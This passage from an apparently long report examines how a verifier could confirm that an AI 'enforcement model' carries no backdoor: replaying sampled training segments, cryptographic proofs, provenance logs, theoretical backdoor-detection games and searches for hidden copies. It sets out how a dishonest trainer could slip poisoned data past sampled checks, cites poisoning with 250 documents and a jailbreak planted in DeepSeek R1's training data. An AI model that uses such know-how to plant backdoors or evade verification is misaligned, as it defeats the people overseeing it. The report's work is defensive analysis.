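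The usual advice on provenance has the same gap. Microsoft and Nvidia tell companies that use public models to "establish provenance before behavior", according to *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Help Net Security, 2026). In practice, a company checks the developer's signature on the model file before it tests the model. A verifier who distrusts the developer has to trace the weights back to the training run that produced them.

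### Repeating parts of the training

The verifier could repeat the entire training run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, reject this as a routine method because a government would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers it checked. They propose that developers hand over a training transcript, which contains the code, the data and copies of the weights saved along the way. The verifier then repeats only parts of the run. *SciCheck* (2026) applies a similar idea to scientists' training runs and adds a way to choose the parts fairly. A procedure that combines the two would go like this:

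1. Before training, the project publishes hashes of its code and data. A public formula turns the data hashes into a random-looking number, which fixes the model's starting weights and the order of the data.
2. During training, the project saves the weights at regular intervals and publishes their hashes.
3. Once those hashes are public, the verifier picks segments of the run at random, using a number that didn't exist earlier, such as one from the next entry in a public ledger.
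4. For each chosen segment, the project hands over the saved weights from its start and the data it used. The verifier checks both against the hashes.
5. The verifier repeats the segment on trusted machines and compares the resulting weights with the ones the project saved.
6. The verifier confirms that the last published hash matches the enforcement model.

Step 1 stops the project from starting with a model that already has a backdoor and claiming that its weights were random. It also prevents the project from steering the training by rearranging the data, because changing a single bit of the data produces different starting weights and a different data order. The delay in step 3 matters because a project that knew the chosen segments in advance could train those honestly and invent the rest.

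*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests putting the trusted machines in a data centre that both sides control. With the full transcript, such a centre could check practically every property of a training run. The paper also proposes that the training chips save snapshots of their share of the weights, ideally signed, so that the project couldn't invent a transcript later. The snapshots would depend on attested hardware, which has the weaknesses described for servers that their owner can open.

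### Allowing for rounding

Even when everyone is honest, the verifier's weights will rarely match the project's exactly. Computers round their results, so the order of additions can change a sum. Suppose a machine keeps four digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. AI chips divide long sums among many small processors, and the order of the additions can vary between runs.

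The verifier therefore needs a tolerance. Choi and colleagues measure the distance between the two sets of final weights and divide it by the average distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved 10 units in both runs and finished 0.02 units apart, the error is 0.2%. The verifier can repeat the segment several times to see how much honest runs differ. If they differ by up to 0.3%, a tolerance of 0.5% would pass this segment. A tighter tolerance might reject honest work, and a looser one would leave more room for a hidden change.

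Repeating segments takes a lot of computation, so Choi and colleagues also devised less demanding tests that a verifier can run on every segment. These rely on a model briefly predicting the data it has just been trained on better than other data. If the project invented the saved weights or skipped much of its declared data, that pattern is missing. In experiments on GPT-2, testing 1% of the data revealed both kinds of cheating. The tests would take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, and repeating 30 segments out of 1,000 would add another 3%.

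### What a dishonest trainer could still do

Like a sample of chips, a sample of segments can easily miss a single bad one. If the verifier repeats 30 of 1,000 segments, the chance of catching the bad one is 3%.

One segment of training data may be enough to plant a backdoor. *AI Integrity*, the report on defending AI systems against secret modification, cites research in which 250 malicious documents backdoored models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. A segment in Choi and colleagues' main experiment contained almost 500 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so 250 documents would easily fit in one.

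The memory tests can't reveal undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know what to test for. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss small additions of data and small edits to the weights, and so can't yet detect inserted backdoors. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because those attempts don't exist when training starts.

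A more recent method, described in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), leaves smaller gaps. It records a fingerprint of the weights at every update and repeats a random 1% of the updates while training continues. Any edit that leaves the fingerprint unchanged has to alter many weights at once, which makes the edit easier to detect. For the largest model tested, which had two billion weights, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. In the paper's tests, the method detected almost every attack that added enough data to plant a backdoor.

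But those tests spread the undeclared data evenly over the run. If each update has a 1% chance of being repeated, a project that put such data into 300 updates would escape detection about 5% of the time. A project that put it all into ten updates would escape detection about 90% of the time, although it isn't clear that a backdoor taught so briefly would last.

The method also depends on a scrambled program that runs on the trainer's own machines and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge or alter this program. That assumption may be reasonable for their intended users, researchers who want others to trust their published results. But a controlling project would have better engineers and more to gain from breaking the program.

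The board could instead insist on repeating every segment, which would roughly double the cost of training. Cost is less of an obstacle here than in routine regulation, since the board needs to check only one enforcement model, and only once. The project could spend less by using a smaller model, but a less capable enforcement model might be easier for the old leadership to fool.

Even repeating the whole training run would not expose poisoned data that the project had declared. The verifier would train on the same examples and get the same backdoor, just as anyone who rebuilt xz from the altered tarball reproduced the attack. Somebody still has to examine the data, and the monitors described in the secret loyalty discussion missed some blatant examples in small samples.

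Some of that data may also come from the project's older models. A model can pass on a preference through text that never mentions it, so the verifier might have to trace the training of those models too.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for sampling and trusted machines. For each update, the project would publish a short proof that the new weights followed from the old weights, the declared code and the declared data, so a verifier could check every update. Zero-knowledge proofs, which Zcash uses to check hidden payments, could do this without revealing the weights or the data.

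These proofs have so far worked on much smaller models than a controlling project would use. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes less than a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. Without a proof, a modern AI chip would probably need a few milliseconds to update a model that small, so the proof may multiply the time by a hundred or more. Liu and Sharma's own largest model was about 200 times bigger, and leading models are far bigger than that.

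*OVIG* (2026) also describes current proof systems as resource-intensive and hard to deploy for routine training of large models. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang are more hopeful in *Zero Knowledge Verification for Frontier AI Training Is Possible* (2026).

Faster proofs would not solve the problem of poisoned data. They would show that the weights came from data with a particular hash, but someone would still have to find out what the model learned from that data.

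### Records of the data and the people who changed it

Tracing the data itself requires records of what developers used and where it came from. *AI Integrity* recommends that developers keep these records in auditable form and filter the data for poisoned content. It also recommends strict access controls and tamper-proof logs to protect the training systems. A good log could show who added a batch of documents or replaced a saved copy of the weights, and when.

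An honest project would benefit from these records too, because its model could contain someone else's backdoor. *AI Integrity* describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text taught the model a way around its safety limits. If the nine-member board found something similar in the enforcement model, a record of where the training data came from could help it tell an outside attack from a plan by the old leadership.

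A dishonest controlling project could put false entries in a tamper-proof log. Outside witnesses could prevent the project from changing entries later, as with a transparency log. But the verifier would also need people in the building to check that the entries were accurate, for example that the files going into the training run were the ones in the log.

According to *AI Integrity*, all these defences remain significantly underdeveloped, and market incentives alone are unlikely to get the necessary work funded. The defences also have to be in place before training starts. If the project trained its enforcement model in 2026 without outside witnesses, nobody could create the missing evidence in 2030, and the board would do better to have the project train a new model under observation.

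### What theory says about finding backdoors

As Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models can carry backdoors that no efficient test can find. Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu approach the problem from the defender's side in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2024). They set up a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function that answers yes or no, and the distribution of inputs that it normally receives.
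2. The rules draw a trigger at random from that distribution and show it to the attacker.
3. The attacker makes a second function that gives the opposite answer on the trigger and the same answer on almost every other input.
4. The defender receives either the honest function with an ordinary input, or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The defender cannot compare the two functions, but does see the trigger if there is one. In this respect, the game is more like monitoring an enforcement model in use than auditing it beforehand.

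A small example shows why the defender can sometimes win. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and every permitted function returns yes above some cutoff and no otherwise. The honest cutoff is 50 and the trigger is 80. To get a no at 80, the attacker has to raise the cutoff to at least 80, which changes the output for at least the 30 numbers from 51 to 80. If the attacker may change the output for only 1% of inputs, the attack can succeed only when the trigger is 50 or 51.

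Suppose the permitted functions include every possible list of 100 answers. The attacker can change the answer at 80 and leave the others alone. The defender can't infer what the answer at 80 should be from the other 99.

Christiano and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. They measure the complexity of a family of functions by the largest number of inputs, d, on which the family can produce every possible pattern of answers. d is 1 for the cutoffs and 100 for the lists. A defender with unlimited computing power can win if the attacker may change the function's answers on only a fraction of inputs much smaller than 1/d. The defender uses the function's answers to many ordinary inputs to predict its answer to the suspicious one, and raises an alarm if the real answer is different.

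This prediction may take far too much computing to be practical. If a computer can efficiently learn a family of functions from examples, it can also efficiently defend that family against backdoors. Christiano and colleagues show that decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, are easier to defend than to learn.

But if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, as many cryptographers believe, no efficient defence exists for programs in general. This method scrambles programs so that it is infeasible to tell apart two that have the same size and always give the same outputs. An attacker could use it to hide the trigger from any defender with realistic computing power.

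These results don't settle whether a particular enforcement model has a backdoor. The proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues don't show that the project's training method could produce an undetectable one. The game's defence works only if the trigger is drawn at random from the ordinary inputs, but a dishonest builder can choose a password that never appears in normal use. The game also assumes yes-or-no answers, while a large language model produces text, and such a model is so complex that the guarantee would hold only if the attacker made a tiny change.

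Both results also concern a finished model. A verifier who has checked the training could find a backdoor that no examination of the weights would reveal. For example, if a builder wrote the backdoor directly into the weights, repeating the declared training in full would probably produce weights without it, and the difference would show unless the edit was small enough to fall within the tolerance. Checking the training does not help if the training data contained the backdoor and nobody recognised it.

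### Copies on undeclared computers

Even if the board could trace every weight in the enforcement model to harmless data, the old leadership might still have a copy of the project's best model that no handover terms restrict. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Since nobody can prove they have deleted such a file, verifiers would have to look for computers that could run it.

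Baker and colleagues divide that search into two tasks. Inspectors have to account for everything known AI data centres do, and make sure that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of AI chips. All six layers of verification in the 2025 working paper could contribute.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Logs of what each chip ran | Some are already common, but others have unsolved problems and insecure chips may need replacing |
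| Network taps | Traffic between chips that doesn't match the declared work | Some could fit existing chips, but engineers still have to develop suitable devices and methods of analysis |
| Power meters and other sensors | More computing than the declared work needs | Some could fit existing chips, but need better estimates and small trusted data centres for checking |
| Whistleblower programmes | Secret work that staff know about | Ready to introduce, but results depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
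| Staff interviews | Inconsistent accounts of what the computers do | Simple and tried in other fields, but accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Sites and activities that the project concealed | Already practised, but other parties can't easily check the findings |

Inspectors could use the power sensors to check for undeclared work. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 identical chips, and inspectors rerun samples of the declared work to estimate how much power all of that work should need. If measured power use is 5% higher, the equivalent of about 500 chips may be doing undeclared work. But if the estimates are accurate only to within 2%, the project could hide the work of 200 chips within the margin of error.

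Baker and colleagues think that a full version of any one layer could verify an agreement alone. But they aim to detect computing that uses thousands of advanced chips for months, enough to develop a leading model. A single secret copy might need only a few dozen chips, so a system that reliably detects an illegal training run could miss the override that matters most in a handover.

Hidden sites are harder to monitor, because inspectors have to know where a chip is before they can attach a meter to it. They would need to track chips from the factory onwards, or learn about the site from someone who worked there. Baker and colleagues also suggest satellite images as a less robust supplement. A large data centre might be visible from above, but a few dozen chips would fit in an ordinary building.

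So for several years the board might have to depend mainly on people reporting what they know. A project that built a secret data centre would need electricians, suppliers and engineers, and any of them could report it. But the old leadership might need only one person with access to the weights to copy them onto a drive and keep it until after the handover.
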